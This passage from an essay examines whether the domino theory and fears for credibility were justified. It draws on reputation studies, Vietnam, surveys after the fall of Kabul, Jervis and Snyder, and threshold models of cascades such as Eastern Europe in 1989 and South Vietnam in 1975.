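| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent more likely |

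The main result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a different data set on crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as a shared border. A country's bad reputation also persisted after its leader changed. The evidence that a good reputation helps is weaker, since the effect disappears unless the analysis accounts for how many disputes a country gets into. That adjustment is sensible because countries that win wars also tend to be in more disputes.

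The row about other challengers is the most relevant to American fears, which were about observers learning from somebody else's crisis. An increase of 60 percent on a small risk is still a small risk for any one pair of countries, but the risks add up. Suppose twenty states each have a 1 percent chance of challenging a country in a given year, and act independently. The chance of at least one challenge is about 18 percent. If yielding raises each state's chance to 1.6 percent, the total rises to about 28 percent. (The starting figures are invented; the 60 percent is the study's estimate.)

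The territorial effect is by far the largest, but yielding in disputes about other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on new territorial challenges. States seem to learn mostly from disputes like their own. Press had already argued that if keeping a commitment earns credibility only in nearly identical cases, it will almost never be worth keeping one for the sake of credibility.

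### Would Vietnam count as backing down?

The American war in Vietnam would not give the United States a bad reputation under this study's main measure, which covers countries that yielded without using force. The United States fought for years and lost more than 58,000 Americans. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge that observers may see a country that fights and loses as weak, or as resolved because it was willing to accept the losses. They cite Egypt, which lost the 1973 war against Israel militarily but gained politically, partly because it had shown resolve by attacking a stronger enemy. When they widened the measure to include countries that fought and lost, the penalty remained but was sometimes smaller.

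The Soviet officials Hopf studied were surprised that Americans had given so much for so little. Their surprise fits the more favorable reading, as does Grieco's finding about defeated countries. The study would apply better if the United States had decided in 1965 to let Saigon fall without sending troops, after years of public promises. The statistics give some support to Johnson's fear of doing so, but they do not imply that the United States had to keep fighting until 1973 to protect its credibility.

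The study also counts only challenges against the country that yielded. It leaves out attacks on third countries under American protection, such as Thailand, and allies changing sides, which worried American officials at least as much. Governments do not back down at random, so a country may yield and then face another challenge because it was vulnerable all along. Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time does not control for temporary weaknesses, such as a revolution or an army in disarray.

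### Allies have more than one fear

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state when Saigon fell, argued that the United States could not abandon friends in one place without endangering friends everywhere. Ten years later, the journalist Leslie Gelb wrote that "few dispute that credibility was lost," according to History News Network. Both were Americans describing what they thought foreigners believed.

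Allies can fear being dragged into a war as well as being left alone in one. A Cato Institute article points out that Acheson thought the United States had to fight in Korea to reassure Europe, but British and French officials worried that the Americans would pull them into a distant war. American and European views also differed over Vietnam. *Did the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* (Good Authority, 2023) describes research by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel, which found that European allies largely welcomed the American withdrawal from Vietnam because it would leave more money, equipment and attention for their own defense.

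This is compatible with the gloomy mood de Borchgrave reported from Europe in 1975, since Congress alarmed his sources more than the defeat did. A withdrawal may suggest to allies that their protector is less willing to fight, but it also makes the protector more able to defend them. That added ability should reassure distant allies more than neighbors of the abandoned country, such as Thailand, which had to live with the winners.

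### Kabul in 2021

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan let researchers measure foreign reactions with modern surveys. In February 2020, the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, to withdraw American troops. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, after the Afghan army collapsed much faster than American officials expected. Pictures of the evacuation reminded many people of Saigon. Chinese state media told Taiwan that if war broke out, its defenses would fall within hours and the United States would not help.

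The political scientists D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China in early 2022. South Korean and Chinese respondents said how confident they were that the United States would defend its allies in general, and South Korea in particular, while Americans estimated how confident foreigners would be. Before asking, the researchers reminded one randomly chosen group of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. A second group also read that the withdrawal might let Washington move military forces to East Asia, and a third got no reminder.

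Americans who received the reminder expected foreigners, including South Koreans, to have less confidence in the United States. Good Authority describes these effects as small but statistically detectable. Among South Koreans and Chinese, the reminder alone made no detectable difference. Those who also read about moving forces to East Asia were more confident in American promises than those who did not, though the increase was not statistically significant when South Koreans were asked whether the United States would defend their country in a conflict within ten years.

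The experiment supports the idea that Americans overestimate how much a retreat damages their reputation abroad. It cannot measure the full effect of the withdrawal, because everyone in the survey had probably heard of it months earlier. If the withdrawal had already lowered South Koreans' confidence, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not show it. The researchers also supplied the argument about shifting forces, so the results show that it persuades people who hear it, but not how many would have thought of it themselves. Afghanistan had no defense treaty with the United States, whereas South Korea has one.

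Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, avoided the first of these problems by using interviews that were already in progress when Kabul fell on August 15. Gallup was asking people around the world whether they approved of the job performance of U.S. leadership. Myrick and Marble compared answers from the 30 days before the fall with those from the 30 days after. Their sample was 17,258 respondents in 24 countries.

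A simple comparison shows approval about 7 percentage points lower after Kabul fell. Part of that gap arose because Gallup interviewed more people in some countries before the fall and more in others after it. Comparing people only with others in the same country reduced the drop to about 3 points. Myrick and Marble prefer an estimate of 4.7 points, which also adjusts for age, gender, education and the existing trend in approval.

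The method works only if no other major event happened at the same time and the people interviewed before and after were similar. Myrick and Marble analyzed news stories and found no competing event, and the two groups had similar characteristics. Dropping interviews from August 13 to 17, when some people were already following the Taliban's advance, did not change the main results. Approval fell in a large majority of the countries, so a few outliers do not explain the average decline.

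Global approval of American leadership had risen by about 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in January 2021. The fall of Kabul reversed between a quarter and two-fifths of that gain, depending on the estimate. The 4.7-point drop was also larger than the effects found in comparable research, where a visit by a foreign leader raised approval of that leader's country by 2.3 points on average and a military dispute lowered it by 1 or 2.

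Approval of Russia's and China's leadership did not rise, including among respondents who thought less of Washington. This result bears most directly on bandwagoning, because many commentators had expected America's rivals to gain what it lost, and officials in Moscow and Beijing promoted that view.

### A worse opinion is not a change of side

Gallup asked about job performance, so someone could have answered "disapprove" because the evacuation was badly organized, because it was cruel to the Afghans left behind, or because the United States could no longer be trusted. Only a loss of trust would fit the fear that allies would defect, and the survey doesn't distinguish it from the other reasons. Duck of Minerva suggested at the time that the damage might be to Washington's reputation for competence and good judgment. Myrick and Marble also leave open how long the drop in approval lasted.

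The sample is not well suited to judging alliances. Only three of the 24 countries (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) belonged to NATO, and the sample left out Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland. The results are a better guide to world opinion than to the views of people who depend on American troops.

Governments may or may not act on what their citizens think. Earlier research on foreign reactions to the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that approval can affect policy, but approval changes far more easily than alliances do. Turkey and Lithuania stayed in NATO despite low approval under Trump, and the 12-point recovery under Biden did not bring in new members.

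American allies did not defect in large numbers after Kabul fell in August 2021. The next month, Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, which will tie it to both countries for decades. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023. These governments were responding to China and Russia, and they might have had private doubts about Washington. But they would hardly have sought closer ties if they had concluded from Afghanistan that American protection was worthless.

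The claim that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan emboldened a rival is harder to dismiss. Senator Roger Wicker argued in 2023 that it gave Russian President Vladimir Putin the confidence to attack Ukraine, which he did six months after Kabul fell. Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, so the withdrawal cannot have created the threat, but it could still have affected Putin's final decision. Testing that would require Russian records like those now available on the Soviet debate over Afghanistan in 1979.

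## Why did American leaders keep the belief?

American leaders had reasons to doubt the domino theory before they sent combat troops to Vietnam. No string of countries had turned communist after China did in 1949, and the CIA's analysts rejected the strong version of the theory in June 1964. The fullest attempt to explain why leaders kept believing it anyway is *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection of essays edited by the political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder.

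### Dominoes and Bandwagons

In describing *Dominoes and Bandwagons*, its publisher points to the wars the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam and asks what accounts for such "exaggerated alarm." The book's essays consider whether domino fears were a rational response to the situation, a psychological reaction or a tactic in domestic politics.

Half of the eight chapters concern American beliefs and the behavior of allies. Jervis writes about domino beliefs in general, with examples from several countries and periods. Walt and Deborah Larson examine whether states bandwagon, and Douglas Macdonald traces the "falling domino principle" to the Truman administration. The other half are about Moscow. Ted Hopf studies what Soviet leaders inferred from their victories in poor countries, Douglas Blum how they saw American policy after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Richard Herrmann why they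 decided to leave. Milan Hauner covers Russian and Soviet strategy in Asia. Most earlier research had dealt with particular dominoes, such as Southeast Asia, and *Democratic Domino Theory*, a later study, singles out the collection for its breadth.

Snyder observes in the introduction, as quoted by Schweller, that "most imperial strategists defending far-flung commitments have feared falling dominoes." Jervis, his co-editor, had already written in *War and Misperception* (1988) that states are prone to fight when they think small losses will set off a self-perpetuating cycle, and that such beliefs are "often incorrect." He allowed that countries sometimes side with a rising power, especially small ones that can do little to stop it. But he thought the leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will resist, and he was struck by how little either superpower had suffered in the Cold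 War from retreats it had expected to be damaging.

The judgment that domino beliefs were "often incorrect" is weaker than saying they always were. It comes from case studies by scholars who partly disagree, not from a count of cascades. Walt found that threatened states seldom join the side that threatens them, while Larson thought weak regimes might do so to survive. Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew few of the lessons Americans feared. Macdonald was the most sympathetic to the officials. He thought domino fears began under Truman as a rational response to an arguably real danger, and only later gained a momentum of their own that distorted how Americans saw the world. Snyder's conclusion and the chapters by Jervis and Larson treat domino effects as dependent on circumstances.

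### Did they believe it at all?

Some critics think American leaders never really held the belief. *Dominoes or Dominance?*, an Antiwar.com article, argues that the Truman administration did fear for Southeast Asia at first, but that after the Korean War military buildup, American leaders knew the balance of power favored them. Eisenhower could ignore the elections that the Geneva agreement had promised Vietnam because he was confident that the communist powers would not respond with force. As late as 1960, China was warning Hanoi that the Americans would not let it reunify Vietnam.

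However, American leaders could be confident about China's army and still fear that Thai or Filipino politicians would lose heart. They expressed that fear in private, where they had little to gain by pretending. Eisenhower voiced it at a closed meeting of the National Security Council, the State and Defense Departments in a secret memorandum to Kennedy, and Johnson on the telephone with men he trusted.

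Even private statements may not show what leaders believed. Jervis points out that historians have to separate what a leader believed from what he wanted others to believe, and that some people form a clear view only after they have acted, to fit what they did. In 1964 the White House wrote the theory into policy before asking the CIA whether it was true. The officials who defended it that autumn may have been sincere, but by then they also had a policy to justify.

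### Losses, allies and Munich

People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value. This helps explain why Johnson would sacrifice so much to keep South Vietnam, but not why he would expect Thailand to be next. To explain that expectation, Jervis adds that leaders realize other states will try to block their gains, yet assume that any loss will lead to more losses.

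Johnson's reaction to events in Indonesia fits this pattern. He thought communist gains had consequences across Asia, but he did not change his view of what was at stake in Saigon after the communist party was destroyed in Indonesia, a country with about six times South Vietnam's population.

Leaders also misjudge how their friends see things. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis gives an example from 1907 and 1908, when President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension in a dispute with Japan so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded that the United States, rather than Japan, needed a warning. Roosevelt had assumed that the British saw him as he saw himself. Jervis thinks such mistakes are common because governments rarely try to reconstruct another government's view, and he suggests that each should have an office to do it.

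In the 1960s the CIA's Board of National Estimates assessed the Asian governments country by country, and its forecasts were better than the president's. Robert McNamara later blamed his misjudgments on "our profound ignorance of the history, culture, and politics" of the region, in a passage that the geographer Patrick O'Sullivan quotes. This excuse describes McNamara and his closest colleagues more accurately than the government as a whole.

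The memory of Munich made a chain of losses easy to imagine, even without a theory, for leaders who had watched Germany expand when they were young officers or congressmen. Germany took Austria in March 1938, the Czech borderlands that October, and most of the remaining Czech lands the following March. It then invaded Poland.

But German troops occupied those countries or stood ready to do so, so the sequence shows how conquest spreads and is little evidence that allies lose confidence. It is also a poor guide to how firmness would have worked. Jervis thinks the appeasers completely misread Hitler, while their opponents failed to see that nothing short of war would stop him. Fighting earlier would have made the war easier to win, but would not have avoided it. The Johnson administration, by contrast, hoped that showing resolve in Vietnam would make later wars unnecessary.

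The New York Review of Books draws another lesson from the same events, that leaders should not make promises they are not prepared to keep. Britain and France guaranteed Poland on March 31, 1939, but a study the magazine discusses finds that neither intended to honor the guarantee. Both thought Germany was so much stronger that they planned only to defend themselves. Someone who remembered Munich this way might have warned Kennedy against making such promises to Saigon. American officials concluded from the 1930s that they should not back down, and paid less attention to the danger of promising too much.

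After 1975, the same habits of mind protected the belief from new evidence. Psychologists find that people's images of others change slowly, even when a good deal of information contradicts them. Washington had trouble with the Soviet Union, Europe and the Third World in the years after Saigon fell, and it was easy to blame each problem on the defeat in Vietnam. Jervis, writing in the early 1980s, thought it was much harder to show that lost resolve explained these problems better than local conditions or growing Soviet power did. He also saw no sharp break from the years before the war.

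Psychology cannot be the whole answer, because the CIA analysts who rejected the theory had also lived through Munich and presumably disliked losses as much as anyone. But unlike Johnson, they did not have to face the voters if South Vietnam fell.

### Who would be blamed?

China's importance to American politics grew quickly. In June 1947, the Joint Chiefs ranked it thirteenth among sixteen countries that mattered to containment. In September 1949, with the communists about to take power, 44 percent of Americans had never heard of the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, or had no opinion of him. Within little more than a year, American soldiers were fighting Chinese troops in Korea, and Republicans were demanding to know who had "lost" China.

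The Democrats who held office in the 1960s remembered this. In his call with Senator Russell on May 27, 1964, Johnson worried that Congress would impeach a president who ran out of Vietnam. The same day, he told McGeorge Bundy that he did not think the place was worth fighting for but did not see how to get out. He also warned Bundy that the communists would keep coming if the United States retreated. His political fear and his strategic fear led to the same decision, so the recordings cannot show which mattered more.

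Jervis thinks governments generally face such pressure. An opposition can more easily turn the public against a government that gives up something the country already has than against one that expands its influence too slowly. Also, if Johnson had let Saigon fall and no other country had followed, he could not have claimed much credit for the countries that did not fall, while everyone would have seen that South Vietnam was lost.

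Domino arguments were also a good way to win support for spending money and risking lives in an unfamiliar country. Acheson had used one to get aid for Greece, and by 1965 most Americans had come to believe the idea. Their belief then limited politicians, since a president who decided that Vietnam did not matter would have had to contradict what he and his predecessors had told voters.

In *Myths of Empire*, another book he published in 1991, Snyder argues that organized groups contribute to this through *logrolling*, in which groups that want different things agree to support one another's demands. The student notes in Wikisum's *Snyder* list the domino theory among the "myths" politicians use to justify expansion, along with the beliefs that whoever attacks first has a large advantage and that opponents are paper tigers who will give way.

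A made-up example shows how this can produce more commitments than the country as a whole would want. Suppose three groups each want the United States to defend a different region. Each group gains 5 units from the commitment it wants and nothing from the other two. Every commitment costs 6 units, of which each group pays 1 and the rest of the public pays 3.

- Each group gains 5 and pays 3 for the three commitments, so it is 2 units better off.
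- The rest of the public pays 9 and gains nothing.
- The country gains 15 and pays 18, so it is 3 units worse off.

None of the groups can tell the public that it supports the deal for its own gain. A theory in which losing one region endangers all the others gives them a common argument, and some of them may come to believe it. American politicians made roughly this kind of bargain in the late 1940s. Some cared mostly about Europe and others mostly about Asia, and by defending both, Truman could get money for the Marshall Plan and NATO from people who would have preferred to help Chiang.

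Logrolling explains the breadth of American commitments better than it explains the decision to fight in Vietnam. Few groups had a large stake in South Vietnam before the troops arrived, and Johnson feared that the war would take money and attention from his domestic programs. Fear of blame fits his behavior better than logrolling does.

The argument outlived the Cold War. In March 2007 President George W. Bush warned that if American forces stepped back from Baghdad too early, "a contagion of violence" could spread across Iraq and in time the region. History News Network's *The Return of the Domino Theory* treats this warning as a revival of the old idea. Defense Priorities' *The Domino Theory refuses to fall* (2024), an opinion piece from a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, says both Kamala Harris and Donald Trump expressed a version of it in their 2024 debate. It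 describes this version as the belief that American interests depend on looking willing to fight anywhere, even over minor stakes.

### The same belief in other empires

Fear of a Republican attack over China cannot explain every case of domino thinking. In 1635, the count-duke of Olivares, who ran the government of Philip IV of Spain, was about to fight France. He predicted that a blow to Milan, Flanders or Germany would be fatal, because if any one of them fell, the rest of the monarchy would follow. Schweller quotes him as saying that Spain would lose Italy and Flanders if it lost Germany, the Indies if it lost Flanders, and the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily if it lost Milan.

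Olivares's policy did more to cause a collapse than the loss of a distant province did. He demanded money and soldiers from the rest of the empire, and Catalonia and Portugal both rebelled in 1640. Spain never regained Portugal, but it still held Milan, Naples, Sicily and much of Flanders at the end of the century.

Expanding powers have hoped for the bandwagoning that American leaders feared. Snyder notes that most rising challengers "have anticipated bandwagon effects." Napoleon wrote in 1794 that once France had overwhelmed Germany, Spain and Italy would "fall of themselves." In 1811 he expected to be master of the world in five years, with only Russia left to crush. He lost most of his army there the next year, and several of his allies changed sides. In May 1943, three months after losing an entire army at Stalingrad, Hitler told Nazi officials that further victories would make world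 domination "practically certain."

Not everyone in a winning government thought this way. Lazare Carnot, who organized the French armies of the 1790s, feared that his country was becoming drunk with victory. He warned in 1794 that taking more territory would weaken France and lead to an endless war.

The examples are a selection of vivid quotations, so we cannot infer from them what share of statesmen agreed with Napoleon. They also seem to conflict with Jervis's view that leaders are slower to expect dominoes to fall in their favor. Perhaps leaders' expectations depend on their position. Napoleon had been winning for years, while the United States and Habsburg Spain were defending many places at once and had more to lose than to gain. Soviet writers in 1973 rarely predicted a chain of victories after Vietnam, which fits Jervis's view better than Snyder's.

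Fear of decline is at least as dangerous as hope. Jervis thinks Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them. Japan's leaders overestimated their chances in 1941, but they might have attacked even without expecting to win, because they thought Japan could not survive as a nation if it gave up China.

### Would caution justify fighting?

A leader can doubt that a cascade will happen and still have a reason to intervene. Suppose a cascade would cost the country 100 units and an intervention that is sure to prevent it would cost 4. If the chance of a cascade is *p*, staying out has an expected cost of:

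*p* × 100

At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss from staying out is 5 units, so intervening is the better choice because it uses only 4. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 2 units, and the country should stay out. The two options are equal at 4 percent.

On this reasoning, critics cannot refute a cautious leader by pointing out that no cascade occurred. If he put the risk at 5 percent, he expected no cascade in nineteen cases out of twenty. Jervis makes the same point about a forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance. If the event doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, and history seldom provides enough similar cases to check it.

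No one could have known whether the risk of a cascade after each loss was 5 percent or 2 percent, even though the higher risk would justify a war and the lower one would not. If the United States lost five allies, one after another, the chance of seeing no cascade would be about 77 percent at a 5 percent risk and about 90 percent at a 2 percent risk. Five losses without a cascade would therefore barely help to tell the two apart.

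The calculation also makes intervention look better than it is, because it assumes that the war will cost what the planners expect, that it will succeed, and that success will remove the danger. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. In every row, staying out carries a 5 percent risk of a cascade.

| What happens if the country intervenes | Expected cost of staying out | Expected cost of intervening |
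|---|---|---|
| War costs 4 and removes the risk | 5 | 4 |
| War costs 12 and removes the risk | 5 | 12 |
| War costs 4 and lowers the risk to 2 percent | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| War costs 4 but has an even chance of failing, which leaves the risk at 5 percent | 5 | 4 + (0.5 × 5) = 6.5 |
| The same, but failure raises the risk to 8 percent | 5 | 4 + (0.5 × 8) = 8 |

Intervening is the better choice only in the first row. If failure leaves the risk unchanged, the war is worth fighting only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. The last row represents a country that publicly declares its credibility is at stake and then loses. Herring and the CIA's analysts thought such declarations had made a defeat in Vietnam more harmful.

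Wars often cost more than planned. The Business Standard's *China's rise heralds return of the domino theory*, a column that defends domino fears as realistic, argues that the United States most likely prevented the feared cascade by investing so much in shoring up threatened positions. But it also calls the cost of Vietnam to America "astronomical" and notes that the attempt to liberate North Korea in 1950 brought China into the war. A leader weighing the costs of intervening in Korea in June 1950 would have had to include some chance of fighting China as well.

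A defender of intervention could reply that the benefits are larger than they look, since fighting in one place may discourage challenges in others. Jervis compares this to a chain store that sells at a loss to ruin a small competitor. The store profits overall only if other competitors believe it will do the same to them. The Vietnam War weakened the similar belief that the United States would fight again, because it made Americans less willing to do so. Less than three years after the last combat troops came home, the Senate refused even to pay for weapons in Angola.

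What officials wrote also sounds more confident than cautious. Kennedy's advisers called a cascade a "near certainty" in 1961, and the Joint Chiefs expected Thailand to go "almost automatically." Defending American policy as insurance against a small risk attributes to these officials a much more modest belief than the one they stated. The absence of a cascade counts against such confident claims. Suppose one adviser gives a cascade a 95 percent chance, another gives it 5 percent, and the president trusts both equally. If no cascade follows, the president should be 95 percent confident in the second adviser.

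### Slater and Macdonald

In 1993 two political scientists debated the theory in the journal *Security Studies*, where they had already been arguing for a year over American policy in the Third World. Jerome Slater, who had reviewed *Dominoes and Bandwagons* in 1992, was a longtime critic of American intervention in poor countries. Macdonald, who had written the book's chapter on Truman, defended the officials.

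Slater rejected the domino theory in the case of Vietnam. He had earlier examined the same fear about Central America in a 1987 article, asking in its title whether the dominoes there would fall and whether it mattered. The second question casts doubt on the figure of 100 in the calculation. If Nicaragua's neighbors had become communist, the United States would have faced several more small, poor and hostile governments close to home, which might have been a nuisance but would hardly have changed the balance of power. If the loss were 20 units instead of 100, a 5 percent chance of it would amount to an expected loss of only 1 unit.

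Macdonald thought that critics had attacked a caricature in which countries topple mechanically. In his view, officials usually saw a cascade as one possibility among several, and one that American action could prevent. They had too little time and information to calculate the best policy. The economist Herbert Simon had argued that people in this position look for a choice that is good enough. Macdonald drew on this idea and saw domino thinking as a way to avoid the worst outcomes. He also thought officials had reason to fear small events, because a minor place can become important very quickly, as China had between 1947 and 1950.

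He also objected to judging leaders by what happened later. Neville Chamberlain thought falling dominoes were unlikely in Europe in the 1930s, while Eisenhower thought they were very likely in Southeast Asia in the 1950s. Critics have called both men wrong in hindsight.

Macdonald is right that leaders should be judged by how they reached their decisions as well as by the results. Truman's officials do fairly well by that standard. In the late 1940s, almost every communist party outside Yugoslavia followed Moscow's line on international questions, so officials could reasonably suppose that a communist victory anywhere would strengthen the Soviet Union. Johnson's officials had less excuse, because China and the Soviet Union had been quarreling openly for years and the government's own analysts had told the administration that a rapid chain of defeats was unlikely.

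## When does political collapse spread?

One collapse has sometimes led to another, and anyone who doubts domino fears has to explain those cases. Communist rule broke down in six East European countries in the second half of 1989. South Vietnam's armed forces, which had about a million men on paper, fell apart in under eight weeks in 1975. In August 2021 the Taliban took almost all of Afghanistan in 11 days. In these cases, people who had obeyed or defended a government for years stopped doing so, partly because they saw others stop.

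### A crowd of 100

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, uses the example of a crowd that might riot to explain how this works. Joining a riot is safer when many others have joined, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A person's *threshold* is the share of the crowd that has to be rioting before he joins. It depends on what he would gain and risk, so two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics.

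Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and the riot grows until all 100 are in it.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

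Granovetter gives a rule that works for any crowd. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people rioting at step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60 percent of people are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share whose threshold for joining is 60 percent or less. The riot stops growing when these two shares are equal, or *F*(*r*) = *r*, where *r* is the share rioting now and *F*(*r*) is the share with thresholds of *r* or less.

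The average threshold is not enough to predict how far a riot will spread. In one hypothetical large crowd, thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 percent, and anyone with a threshold below zero is an instigator. If the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the thresholds are, is 12 percentage points, about 2 percent of the crowd start rioting and the riot stops at about 4 percent. If it is 13 points, nearly 3 percent start and almost everyone eventually joins.

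Real crowds are probably less fragile than the 100 people in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. If someone with a threshold of 2 joins by mistake when only one person is rioting, the riot continues.

The model gives domino theorists a mechanism, but to predict a cascade from the fall of one country, they would also have to know how close the next government was to giving way. Sceptics have a similar problem, because a country that stayed calm after one shock may have been only a few people short of an uprising.

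### People who hide what they think

Thresholds are especially hard to observe under a dictatorship. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that this is why revolutions surprise almost everyone. He published the article some months before the revolutions in Eastern Europe, and his main example was Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, CIA analysts judged his position very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

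Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. He calls this *preference falsification*. Siding with the stronger party brings company, favors and safety. But pretending causes psychological strain, which grows with a person's dislike of the side he claims to support.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let *S* be the share of people who openly oppose the government. Siding with the government is worth 10 × (1 − *S*) units, and siding with the opposition is worth 10 × *S*. Someone who hates the government also gains 5 units from being honest about it. He therefore joins the opposition when:

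10*S* + 5 > 10(1 − *S*)

This is true only if *S* is above 0.25. Even if everyone hates the government, nobody will speak out if nobody else has. Now suppose the government loses its foreign backing and can offer only 4 units instead of 10. The condition becomes 10*S* + 5 > 4(1 − *S*), which holds even when *S* is zero. Everyone then speaks out against the government, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

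The table gives the thresholds for three kinds of people. A supporter gets the 5 units for honesty by siding with the government, and an indifferent person gets 2.5 either way.

| Private view of the government | Open opposition needed when the government offers 10 | Open opposition needed when it offers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hates it | 25% | None |
| Indifferent | 50% | 29% |
| Supports it | 75% | 64% |

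In a country where 30 percent of people hate the government, 40 percent are indifferent and 30 percent support it, nothing happens at first. After the government loses its backing, the 30 percent who hate it act. That is enough to bring in the indifferent, and once 70 percent are in opposition, the supporters change sides too.

Protests can also reveal how the state will respond. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) describes how Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann used such ideas to explain 1989. The boldest protesters showed others how widespread discontent was, and what happened to them gave everyone else information about the regime.

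The theory is hard to test in advance, because a contented country and one close to revolt can look alike from outside. Evidence about private opinion helps to tell them apart. Confidential surveys by a research institute in Leipzig recorded a steep fall in young East Germans' attachment to their state in the late 1980s, before many of them were willing to protest.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Nation's *Empire Falls* describes the East European revolutions of the 1940s and 1950s as largely imposed by the Kremlin. Soviet troops crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, so anyone thinking of protesting had to worry about Soviet troops as well as the local police.

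The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reduced that fear. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. East Europeans could not be sure he meant it until somebody tested it.

In June 1989, Poland's Solidarity, an opposition movement based on a trade union, won all but one of the parliamentary seats open to it. By late August Poland had a noncommunist prime minister, and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks. Hungary's reform-minded communists opened their border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left. People in the region still disagree about who deserves the credit. The New York Review of Books notes that Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reformers, while Poles like to emphasize the visits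 of the Polish pope, John Paul II.

The weekly marches in Leipzig most closely resemble Granovetter's crowd. About 70,000 people marched on Monday, October 9, despite widespread fear that the police would shoot, but the police held back. More than 100,000 came the next Monday, and the crowd perhaps doubled the week after that. The ruling party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, on October 18, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

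The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* argues that the East German demonstrators also drew encouragement from Hungary and Poland. Bulgaria's leader lost his post on November 10. Students in Prague began protesting little more than a week after the Wall opened, and a general strike followed before the end of November. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December in a revolution that killed more than a thousand people, most of them after he had fled.

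The revolutions also got faster. Poland took about six months to go from opening talks with Solidarity to having a new prime minister. In Czechoslovakia, parliament abolished the Communist Party's guaranteed leading role 12 days after the first student march. If Soviet restraint had affected each country separately, the later revolutions would have had no obvious reason to move faster. The acceleration suggests that people were also learning from their neighbors, though hard-line governments that had refused to compromise may simply have been more prone to sudden collapse.

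In *The Domino Theory Reconsidered*, Caplan calls Eastern Europe a much better example of a domino effect than Southeast Asia. He writes that once Soviet intervention looked unlikely, communism crumbled in every East European communist state outside the Soviet Union in less than a year. This is slightly too strong, since Albania's communists won an election as late as 1991. But he is right that the collapse spread after a great power stopped protecting its allies.

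American officials had feared that their own allies would fall away in much the same circumstances. But Soviet troops had been protecting East European governments from their own citizens, while American troops were in West Germany to keep out the Soviet army. No large part of the West German population was waiting for them to leave so that it could overthrow the government.

Romania fits this explanation less well than the other five countries. Soviet troops had left in 1958, and Ceaușescu had kept his distance from Moscow, so he lost less when Moscow held back. His rule depended on his own army and secret police, and it ended after the army changed sides. News of the other revolutions may have mattered more there than anything Gorbachev did.

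### South Vietnam's army in 1975

South Vietnam's soldiers also relied on an outside power. After the last American combat troops left in 1973, Congress reduced military aid, and commanders had to ration shells and fuel. In early January 1975 North Vietnamese troops captured Phuoc Long, a province north of Saigon, and the United States did not resume bombing. Hanoi's leaders concluded that the Americans would probably stay out, but they expected the war to last into 1976.

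The collapse began in the Central Highlands. North Vietnamese troops attacked the town of Ban Me Thuot on March 10 and held most of it within two days. On March 14 President Nguyen Van Thieu decided to abandon much of the highlands and concentrate his forces elsewhere. His officers had almost no time to plan the withdrawal. Soldiers, their families and other civilians fled together down a neglected road under fire, and most of the troops never reached the coast as organized units.

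Panic then spread along the coast. Hue fell on March 25, and Da Nang, the country's second-largest city, fell within five days. Many soldiers left their units to find their wives and children and get them out. A soldier who stayed after the neighboring unit left could expect to face the enemy alone, and the roads and ports might soon close.

Soldiers of the South Vietnamese 18th Division had heard about Da Nang but still defended Xuan Loc, a town east of Saigon, for nearly two weeks in April against a larger force. By then, however, North Vietnam had enough troops to go around them. Thieu resigned on April 21, and Saigon surrendered nine days later.

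It is hard to say how much of this was due to expectations. North Vietnam had a large army with tanks and artillery and might have won without any panic, though more slowly. Most South Vietnamese soldiers who gave up were trying to survive and did not join the other side. Their flight was a cascade, but not bandwagoning in Walt's or Schweller's sense.

### The surrender deals in Afghanistan

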